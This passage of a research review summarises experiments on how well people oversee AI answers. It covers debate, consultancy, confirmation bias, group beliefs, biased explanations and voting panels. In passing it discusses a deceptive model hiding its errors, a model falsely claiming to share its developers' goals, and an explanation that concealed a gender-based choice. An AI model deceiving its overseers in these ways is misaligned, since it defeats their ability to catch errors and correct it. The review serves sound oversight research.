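Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also reached the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases in which the model was right. Always deferring to the model would have avoided those mistakes but lost the 72 corrections.

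Good questioning produced 40 of the 72 corrections, or about a fifth of all the cases in which GPT-3.5 was wrong. In these 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In the remaining 12, participants had learned nothing useful or were right for an incidental reason, such as entering the opposite of the answer they meant.

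Reading the prepared arguments reduced the model's influence on participants. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 5 on average without the arguments, and by about 2.9 with them. Someone who began at 50% confidence in that answer would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. Participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001).

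This last result is the best evidence in the study that two-sided arguments help, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. They had planned to test whether the arguments made participants better at following right answers more than wrong ones, and they found no significant effect. Participants who received the arguments also read a warning that at least one of the two must contain a problem, such as bad logic or an invented fact. The other participants had no such warning, so the warning, rather than the arguments themselves, may have made people more cautious.

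Participants with both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. The average Brier score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them, where lower is better. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. Giving the right answer a probability of 90% scores 0.1² = 0.01, and giving it 10% scores 0.9² = 0.81. Some versions add up the squared gaps for all possible answers, which doubles the score when there are two.

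The group that resisted the model's errors better scored worse, which may seem odd. As an example, two evaluators could side with the model on every question, with one always giving the model's answer a probability of 80% and the other 60%.

| Brier score | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who says 80% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Evaluator who says 60% | 0.21 | 0.26 |

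The cautious evaluator outscores a more confident one only with the less accurate model. Recchia and colleagues explain their result similarly. The two groups were about equally accurate, but participants who did not see the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right. With a less accurate model, the two-sided arguments might have improved the score.

The researchers also tried to turn good questioning into better training material. They showed GPT-3.5 one of each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions, which it normally answered correctly 75% of the time. None of the 192 strategies raised its accuracy by ten percentage points, the target for a bonus. The best reached 84.9%, but Recchia and colleagues think this was mainly because the long conversation gave the model more opportunity to reconsider.

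### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

Participants may have failed because they had nothing to check the model against. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people internet access and much more time. This study is the main experiment in the version published at the 2026 AAAI conference. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, stated a new probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and stated a final probability. They could not use other AI systems. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

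Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking each answer. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the possible translations.

Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, again close to the 75% they would have got by deferring to GPT-4. The suggestions may even have done slight harm, since participants who had them moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right but no less when it was wrong. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a lay person towards the right answer.

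On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. Participants initially believed that GPT-4 was probably right, and seem to have counted support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion.

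It can be reasonable to become more confident after a search that finds nothing wrong. Suppose the search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If an evaluator starts out 75% confident that an answer is right and finds no contradiction, the odds that it is right rise from 3:1 to 4.5:1 (3 × 0.90 ÷ 0.60), or 82%. An evaluator who reasons correctly will therefore sometimes be 82% confident in a wrong answer.

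But this can't explain an increase in average confidence in wrong answers. In the example, 40% of wrong answers would produce a contradiction, and the evaluator's confidence in those would fall to 43%. Average confidence in wrong answers would therefore drop from 75% to about 66%. If research is informative and people interpret it correctly, it should lower their confidence in wrong answers on average, even if it often fails to expose them.

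Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that GPT-4 may have failed on these 12 questions because they are misleading, and whatever misled it may also have misled people who searched the internet. Researchers could separate this from confirmation bias by comparing people who saw GPT-4's answer before investigating the questions with people who investigated the same questions without seeing it.

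Participants' written comments do give evidence of confirmation bias. One who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", treating not finding contrary evidence as confirmation. Another could not follow the legal question and knowingly deferred to GPT-4 because it was usually right, which was sensible for someone who could not judge the evidence. Confirmation bias can lead to the same final answer as deference, but it also makes people think they have checked that answer.

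*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar gap between checking and finding errors in a study of 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing any AI output. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as for people who saw GPT-4's answers, but it varied much more from person to person. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58.3%. The AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones by drawing both towards 75%. This is only weak evidence, because the group was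 small and recruited separately. If the explanation is right, a developer who wants ratings that add information the model lacks should let at least some good researchers work before they see its answer. In line with this, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites a 2026 finding that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

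Hiding the answer may not be enough if evaluators can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim and may be inclined to believe it because the model is competent at other things.

### Older models and stronger ones

The models in these experiments are several generations old. Recchia and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and the earlier debates used models of about the same age. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how accurate people would be with a current model.

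Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, and Recchia and colleagues add that a competently deceptive model could hide its errors. In the AAAI version, they write that they know of no published test in which an oversight procedure outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. They tested only two simple procedures, neither of them a multi-round debate, so their own results are not evidence against debate.

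*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar deference on 122 questions selected because the AI had low confidence in its answers. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers to each question. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing two answers evidently did not make them sceptical enough. Unlike in Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants did not see an argument for each answer.

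In a more promising condition of the same experiment, participants answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. They did not show the same imbalance between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. A person who can't judge a legal conclusion may still be able to check whether a statute contains a particular exception. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a formal treatment of such checks, the reliability of the whole procedure depends on how often a single check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues' participants had both problems, since most of GPT-4's suggested checks were unlikely to expose its errors, and people who followed them often took the lack of a contradiction as proof.

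Debate could also improve training if AI systems do the judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a weaker model gives a stronger one better training feedback after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer. It cites earlier work that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Using AI judges may not avoid the biases described here, because researchers have found confirmation bias in language models too.

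## Experiments on beliefs that evaluators share with their group

Recchia and colleagues tested evaluators on subjects that included evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, about which most people have no opinion. But many people have opinions about vaccines, immigration or who would make a good engineer, and they often hold the same ones as their family, party or profession. When such an opinion is mistaken, an AI's explanation may fail to correct it, or may make the evaluator surer of it.

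Three kinds of shared belief can affect an evaluation. The first is a belief about the subject, as when someone from a community that distrusts vaccines sees little merit in an AI's argument that a vaccine is safe. The second is a stereotype about the people being judged, as when a recruiter who expects men to be better engineers readily accepts an AI's reasons for preferring a man. The third is an attitude to the AI, as when supporters of a party dismiss a chatbot's arguments because they have heard that it favours their opponents. The first two affect how people evaluate some of the AI's answers more than others, while the third can affect how they evaluate all of them.

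To show that a bias comes from a group, researchers have to find out what evaluators believe or which group they belong to, then compare groups, but many experiments do only part of this.

### Beliefs about the subject

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the 121 claims against scientific articles.

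Judges first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, and answered again. In consultancy, the model argued for a randomly assigned side. The analysis covered 448 sessions of each kind.

| Share of right answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
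| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, because consultancy made them less accurate, and 4.7 points among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues describe the sceptics' difference as not significant in their text (p = 0.2). Their figure caption gives p < 0.01, but with about 220 sessions of each kind, a gap of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance.

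It is also uncertain whether debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13) in a direct test that accounted for repeated judgments by the same person.

The consultancy sessions show both overtrust and undertrust. The next table sorts the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right and whether the consultant's position was right.

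| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Mainstream judge ended with the right answer | Sceptical judge ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 62 of 68 (91.2%) | 59 of 67 (88.1%) |
| wrong | right | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 31 of 43 (72.1%) |
| right | wrong | 30 of 76 (39.5%) | 39 of 64 (60.9%) |
| wrong | wrong | 4 of 43 (9.3%) | 13 of 47 (27.7%) |

Judges gave up a correct answer in 71 of the 140 sessions where a consultant argued against it (overreliance), and kept a wrong answer in 21 of the 83 sessions where a consultant correctly argued against it (underreliance). On Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, judges had a RAIR of 74.7% and an RSR of only 49.3%.

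Judges more often failed by giving in too easily than by resisting the consultant. They switched to the consultant's answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (about 60%) in which the two disagreed, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement from a consultant frequently triggered resistance.

In 90 sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for it. The judge still had the wrong answer at the end of 73 of them. Confirmation bias could explain this, but so could the lack of an opposing argument, which left the judge little reason to reconsider.

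Mainstream and sceptical judges differed mainly in how they responded to wrong consultants. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended with its answer in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. When it was right, the figures were 86% and 82%. Attitudes to AI may have contributed to this result, since people who doubt official accounts of COVID-19 may also be slower to accept an AI's account of the evidence. However, the two groups' accuracy after consultancy did not differ significantly once the researchers controlled for political stance and experience with language models (p = 0.11).

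The experiment provides less evidence about shared beliefs than its design might lead readers to expect. Sceptics started out nearly as accurate as mainstream judges, probably because a general belief about COVID-19 often doesn't settle a specific claim. Someone convinced that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks work less well. The researchers also recorded whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer, which is different from whether it agreed with the judge's group. To find out whether people are more easily persuaded by arguments that support their group's view, the researchers would need to classify each claim by the group whose general view it supports.

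The consultant was wrong about half the time, as in earlier experiments with assigned consultants, which favours debate in the comparison. Across both groups, judges ended with the consultant's answer in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, their accuracy would exceed the 70.1% they reached with debate.

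Debate made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate than consultancy did. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, but they were overconfident after both.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to simulate the two groups by giving GPT-4o each human judge's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates, the simulated judges agreed with their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o without these details (67.9%) and not far above the 50% expected by chance. Although the simulated judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, they are therefore a poor substitute for real group members in this kind of research.

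Political agreement can affect trust in a whole system as well as in a single claim. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 participants. People accepted and relied on AI more when they thought the slant of its text or images matched their own politics. They were also more willing to let it use sensitive functions of their phones and to support its use in approving loans or moderating social media. Messer attributes this to people taking political agreement as a sign of objectivity.

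Sharing someone's politics does not make a system better at assessing loans, so the extra trust in that case looks like overtrust. People's greater acceptance of political text is harder to classify, because such text often has no known right answer. People who already like a system may also perceive more agreement with it, so an experimenter would have to vary the slant independently to be sure which came first.

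### Stereotypes about the people being judged

Developers often hope that explanations will expose AI errors that follow a stereotype. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether they do in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's errors tended to follow the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women.

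The researchers trained two models that gave identical recommendations but relied on different words. One group of participants saw highlighted words associated with gender, another saw highlighted words relevant to the occupation, and a third saw no explanation.

Neither explanation made participants more accurate, and neither helped them override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. But the explanations affected which recommendations participants overrode. Participants who saw gendered words went against the stereotype more often, whether or not the AI was right. For example, they classified a woman as a professor when the AI had recommended "teacher". Participants who saw words relevant to the occupation followed the stereotype more often, for example by classifying more men as professors, including some who were teachers.

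Gallaga reports a 4.5 percentage point difference in overrides in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas. The additional overrides were no more accurate than the others.

These overrides still made the decisions fairer in one sense, because they reduced the difference in error rates between men and women. This can happen without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose an AI labels 20 women as teachers, ten of whom are really professors. Someone who overrides eight of these labels at random will correct about four errors and make about four new ones. The total number of errors stays about the same, but some are now teachers mistaken for professors.

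Participants also judged the AI to be less fair when they saw gendered words in its explanations, and those who thought it unfair overrode it more often. Both models gave the same recommendations, so neither model's results were fairer. Participants were judging the words the AI appeared to use, which did not show how its errors were distributed between men and women. A developer could therefore make a system look fairer by removing gendered words from its explanations without changing its recommendations.

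Bias is harder to see when a system uses a proxy, a feature correlated with gender or race, instead of gender or race itself. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They added an invented gender or university to real loan records, and trained the AI on data skewed against women or against graduates of women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.

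Some participants saw explanations of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. These helped them notice unfairness when the AI used gender directly, but not when it used the university. With both kinds of bias, participants who saw explanations agreed more with the AI's biased predictions, which made their decisions less fair. Even those who noticed the bias did not necessarily correct for it.

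After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the AI gave favourable predictions to women much less often than to men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. When the AI's bias operated through the applicant's university, participants who received both pieces of information, or one piece along with explanations, recognised the unfairness more often and predicted repayment for more applicants from the disadvantaged group. Explaining the pattern across applicants helped participants in ways that explaining individual predictions had not.

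Part of this improvement may have come about because the researchers did not mention fairness until after the first set. Participants may then have realised what the study was about and favoured women for that reason. Favouring them also brings the rates of favourable predictions closer together whether or not the additional applicants repay, so closer rates alone do not show that people had become better at finding the AI's errors.

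Explanations mentioning gender made people resist the bias in the biographies but accept it in the loan decisions, perhaps because the explanations took different forms. The highlighted words in the biographies could all be gendered, whereas the loan explanation listed gender alongside several other features, some of which looked like sensible reasons to refuse a loan.

### An explanation that conceals the bias

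In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested explanations that gave no hint of gender. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates based on photographs and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendations, then another 20 alone. When the candidates were a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half.

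Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example, that the AI would have chosen candidate B if B's education score had been higher. The software produced each explanation by picking a feature on which the rejected candidate scored lower. The scores were real, but the recommendation depended only on gender.

Of the 294 participants whose data passed the quality checks, only eight mentioned noticing any systematic bias. When the candidates were comparable, participants followed the AI about 70% of the time. The explanations did not significantly change how often they followed it (p = 0.123) or how much they trusted it (p = 0.382).

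Fok and Weld argued that an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual process matters little for a single decision. These results show why it can matter over a series of decisions. A participant could confirm that candidate B had the lower education score, and do the same for every other pair, without ever learning that the AI always preferred men. A faithful explanation would have named gender each time.

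Kuhl and Bush also compared participants' choices before and after they worked with the AI. Those who had seen no explanations moved towards the AI's preferred gender, while those who had seen explanations moved away from it (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). The researchers suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because participants were implicitly aware of the bias.

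This reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It comes from only 130 of the 294 participants, because the researchers counted only choices between candidates with equal total scores, and not everyone had such choices both before and after working with the AI. That left 31 to 37 people in each of the four groups. Resistance also doesn't fit well as an explanation, because almost nobody reported noticing anything to resist.

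### Charts of an AI's racial bias

A system can tell people about a bias at the moment of decision instead of leaving them to infer it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people decide whether to grant parole to candidates based on real criminal records. They assigned each record equally to Black and white candidates and to men and women, so that race and sex gave no information about who had reoffended.

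Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which racial group, and which features contributed to the bias. The recommendations were right half the time. The researchers generated the charts at random, half with high bias and half with low bias, so the charts did not indicate whether a recommendation was right.

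Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). But this comparison combines the high-bias and low-bias charts. If people followed the AI less when the chart showed high bias and more when it showed low bias, the two effects could cancel out. Comparing the two kinds of chart would better test whether participants used the information.

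Daish and colleagues report that decisions were significantly fairer with the charts than when participants worked alone. For each participant, they measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group's was higher. They made similar comparisons for other kinds of error and between men and women. However, participants made a different number of decisions in each condition, which can affect these differences even when nobody is biased.

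For example, an unbiased evaluator who judges four Black and four white candidates might by chance get three right in one group and two in the other, a difference of 25 percentage points. Such chance differences tend to shrink with more decisions. The fourth row of the table shows the average difference to expect from an unbiased evaluator who has a 60% chance of getting each decision right.

| | No AI | AI's recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
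|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Difference in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Difference expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The observed differences shrink in much the same way as those expected by chance. Daish and colleagues say a simulation before the study showed that the unequal number of decisions would not have a significant effect, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. The smaller differences are therefore weak evidence that the charts made people fairer. Giving every participant the same number of cases in each condition would remove this doubt.

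The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its score on a standard usability questionnaire from 72.8 out of 100 with the recommendation alone to 65.2. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in 65% of cases and its direction in 60%, so many evidently did not take in what the chart showed.

### Attitudes to the AI

A group's attitude to an AI can matter even when the group has no settled view of the question. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 people in the United States who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

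Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. One was blank, and another mentioned that AI can be biased, without saying in whose favour. The other two warned that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party the participant opposed. The stronger warning also showed a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

| | Blank screen | Strong warning |
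|---|---|---|
| Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (on a scale from 0 to 4) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Participants who gave up the belief entirely | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the milder warning reduced it by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than the general statement about bias did, so people were responding to the suggestion that the AI favoured the other side, not just to the idea that it might be biased.

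The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and it persisted whether or not the mistaken belief suited the participant's own party. This helps to separate participants' attitudes to the AI from their beliefs about the subject. For instance, a Republican who supported rent control had no party position to defend, but could still distrust an AI that seemed to favour Democrats.

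People who saw the strong warning wrote more during the conversation and argued more, according to a language model that compared the transcripts. If the warning had led them to dismiss whatever ChatGPT wrote without considering it, they would presumably have written less. The pattern looks more like confirmation bias, in which people work harder to find fault with arguments from a source they see as hostile.

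If economists are right about these questions, the reduced persuasion is a form of undertrust. But ChatGPT argued for the economists' view every time. With an AI that was often wrong, the same warning might have improved people's accuracy by protecting them from false arguments. To learn whether such warnings make people more discerning or just more resistant, researchers would have to include some conversations in which ChatGPT defends a mistaken view.

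An AI may also reduce partisan reactions if people think of it as neutral. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people judged fact-checks in a less partisan way when the fact-checks were labeled as coming from AI rather than from human experts. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, a 2025 experiment on political news, found that people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but considered the AI less biased. Participants still found a story less credible the further the news outlet's politics were from their own.

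These findings are compatible with the effect of the warnings. Most people who saw the blank screen in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinions yet about the political bias of language models, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. An AI label can presumably calm partisan reactions only while people do not associate the AI with a party. The researchers note that politicians on both sides have begun to accuse AI systems of bias, so results from a few years ago may not last.

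Colleagues can also come to share an attitude to a tool, as Lebovitz and colleagues observed among breast specialists. To separate the effect of a profession's attitude from the effect of its tools' quality, an experimenter would have to give members of different professions the same advice and explanations on cases they could all judge.

### Where researchers measured group membership

The experiments differ in how much they reveal about the evaluators' own groups.

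| Experiment | What identified the group or bias | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | A survey of each judge's beliefs about COVID-19 | Mainstream and sceptical judges |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Each participant's party | Democrats and Republicans |
| Messer | Participants' politics and the slant they perceived in the AI | More and less perceived agreement |
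| Kuhl and Bush | Participants' gender, and their choices before they saw the AI | Types of advice and explanation |
| Daish and colleagues | Participants' sex and ethnicity | Decisions with and without the AI and charts |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | A stereotype in the AI's errors | Types of explanation |
| Goyal and colleagues | A bias that the researchers built into the AI | Explanations and disclosures |

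In the experiments on stereotypes, the researchers mostly assumed that participants shared a common prejudice, or studied how people responded to a prejudiced AI. Kuhl and Bush, and Daish and colleagues, recruited samples balanced by gender and ethnicity, but their main tests did not compare these groups' responses to the explanations, so their results cannot show whether, for example, men accepted reasons for preferring a man more readily than women did.

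Even a comparison of group averages can miss a shared bias, because sceptical and mainstream judges could be equally accurate overall but wrong about different claims. If a bias comes from the group, its members should tend to make the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions covered 121 claims, about seven sessions per claim, so their data might allow a rough test of whether sceptics' errors overlapped more with other sceptics' errors than with mainstream judges'.

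## Experiments with several evaluators

Organisations often have several people judge the same output, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. Whether this works depends on how accurate each person is and how much their errors overlap. If sceptics tend to be wrong about the same claims, for example, asking three of them is hardly better than asking one.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

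Suppose three judges each have a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so

majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is usually wrong.

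Judges who read the same explanation rarely make fully independent errors. Suppose that in half of the cases something leads all three judges to the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. Voting adds nothing in those cases, so overall accuracy falls from the 64.8% expected with independent errors to 62.4%, the average of 60% and 64.8%. Adding more judges could not raise accuracy above 80%, because they would still be wrong in 40% of the cases where they all give the same answer.

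A shared prejudice does more damage because it concentrates the errors in particular cases. In the earlier example of the tax office whose AI flags businesses for audit, suppose half of those businesses are restaurants and half are software firms. Auditors in one office think cash businesses cheat, so they judge 85% of the software firms correctly but only 35% of the restaurants. Auditors in another office have the opposite weakness. Every auditor is right 60% of the time on average, and their errors are independent within each type of business.

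| Auditors who vote | All from one office | From both offices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | – |
| 3 (two and one) | 61% | 66% |
| 7 (four and three) | 59% | 74% |

As a panel from one office grows, its accuracy approaches 50%, because it gets nearly every software firm right and nearly every restaurant wrong. The mixed panels do better, even though their members are no more accurate individually. Diversity helps here only because the two offices make their mistakes on different businesses. If the members of a panel had different ages and backgrounds but all distrusted restaurants, the panel would gain nothing from its diversity, and adding members would amplify its prejudice.

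The same reasoning applies to ratings used for training. In the earlier hypothetical, raters approved 80% of a model's plain answers and 89% of its polished ones, even though the polished ones were wrong more often. If three such raters voted on each answer, they would approve 85% of the plain answers and 94% of the polished ones. The gap would still be nine points, so training would favour the polished style as much as before.

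### Votes after an AI debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues studied 507 people who judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between the specific claims that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it had funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. The false claim fitted the false general statement.

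Some participants then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which defended one claim in three turns of up to 100 words.

| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Single judges (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence (the same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

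All three improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point improvement for single judges is probably an overestimate. In two other experiments in the paper that began with the same procedure, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about ten points.

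Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group's majority would have been. No one voted in the experiments. The majorities improved by 19.4 points, while the 216 group members improved by about 13 points individually. The significance tests compare the groups before and after the debate, so they do not show that voting is better than using one judge.

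The majority formula can account for that difference. Individuals were right 45.4% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, an improvement of 13 points. If their errors were independent, majorities would be right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% after. By this estimate, voting made the groups slightly less accurate than individuals before the debate, when members were usually wrong, and about four points more accurate after it. The four-point gain is the useful figure, because an organisation would take the vote after the debate. The formula's close match with the observed results is partly luck, because a percentage based on 72 groups has a margin of error of about 11 points.

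In half of the groups, most members started with the true general belief, and in the other half most started with the false one, so the results also show what happens when the majority of a group is mistaken at the start.

| After the debate | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in the three experiments | 70% | 44% |
| Majority vote, by the belief most members held | 83% | 42% |

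Voting widened the gap from 26 points to 42, as expected mathematically when one kind of group is usually right and the other usually wrong. The figures are approximate because there were only 36 groups of each kind and some members did not share their group's main belief. The beliefs concerned subjects such as quantum computers and black holes, on which few families or parties have a position, so people did not necessarily inherit these shared mistakes from a group.

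### Giving confident judges more weight

A simple majority vote gives a guess the same weight as an informed answer. The Bayesian form described earlier weights the votes better if judges' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each vote then multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by that judge's odds of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while five judges who are each right 60% of the time together multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the one judge should outvote the five.

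Researchers rarely know each judge's accuracy, so Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by stated confidence instead. Two people who chose one claim with confidence of 30 and 40 could lose to one person who chose the other with confidence of 90. This was the most accurate procedure in the study, but it got only two more groups right than a simple majority did, 47 out of 72 instead of 45.

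There is better evidence that confidence carries some information about accuracy. Of the pooled answers people gave after reading a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the answers met that threshold, so an organisation that relied only on those answers would need another way to settle the rest.

Weighting evaluators' judgments by their confidence would work poorly after consultancy, which made people more confident but no more accurate. It could also strengthen a shared prejudice. For example, auditors who think cash businesses cheat may be most confident about the restaurants they misjudge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the question of whether to discount a rater's less confident choices or to discount raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Discounting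 poorly calibrated raters would give the overconfident auditors less influence, if someone had checked enough of their past decisions on restaurants.

### Discussion among the judges

A vote uses only people's answers, whereas a discussion lets them exchange reasons. AISI also lists the effect of discussion on ratings as an open question, and notes an earlier finding that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy. However, much of the research on the wisdom of crowds concerns numerical estimates and forecasts. If one person guesses too high and another too low, a compromise brings them closer to the truth, but opposite answers to a yes-or-no question have no midpoint.

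In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, 127 people who had read a debate discussed it in small groups in an online chat room. A researcher encouraged everyone to take part and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and seven did the reverse. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71. If votes are to be weighted by confidence, it is therefore better to ask people how confident they are before the discussion.

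Another 105 people each held a discussion with two AI systems, each defending one of the two claims, without knowing what they were talking to. Participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. The AI systems may have had little to add, since participants had just read a debate between two other AI systems on the same question.

The participants were strangers who knew little about the subject and had all read the same text, so they had few facts to share. Specialists who had each examined different evidence would have more to tell one another, so these results do not show that discussion is useless.

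### Groups that must agree on an answer

Juries and committees usually discuss a case and decide together, and an AI's advice can influence that process. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using a short profile and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. The groups talked in a chat room and had to agree on an answer. COMPAS gave no explanation and was right about 57% of the defendants in the pool.

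| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted its wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected its right predictions | 37% | 24% |
| Right final decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

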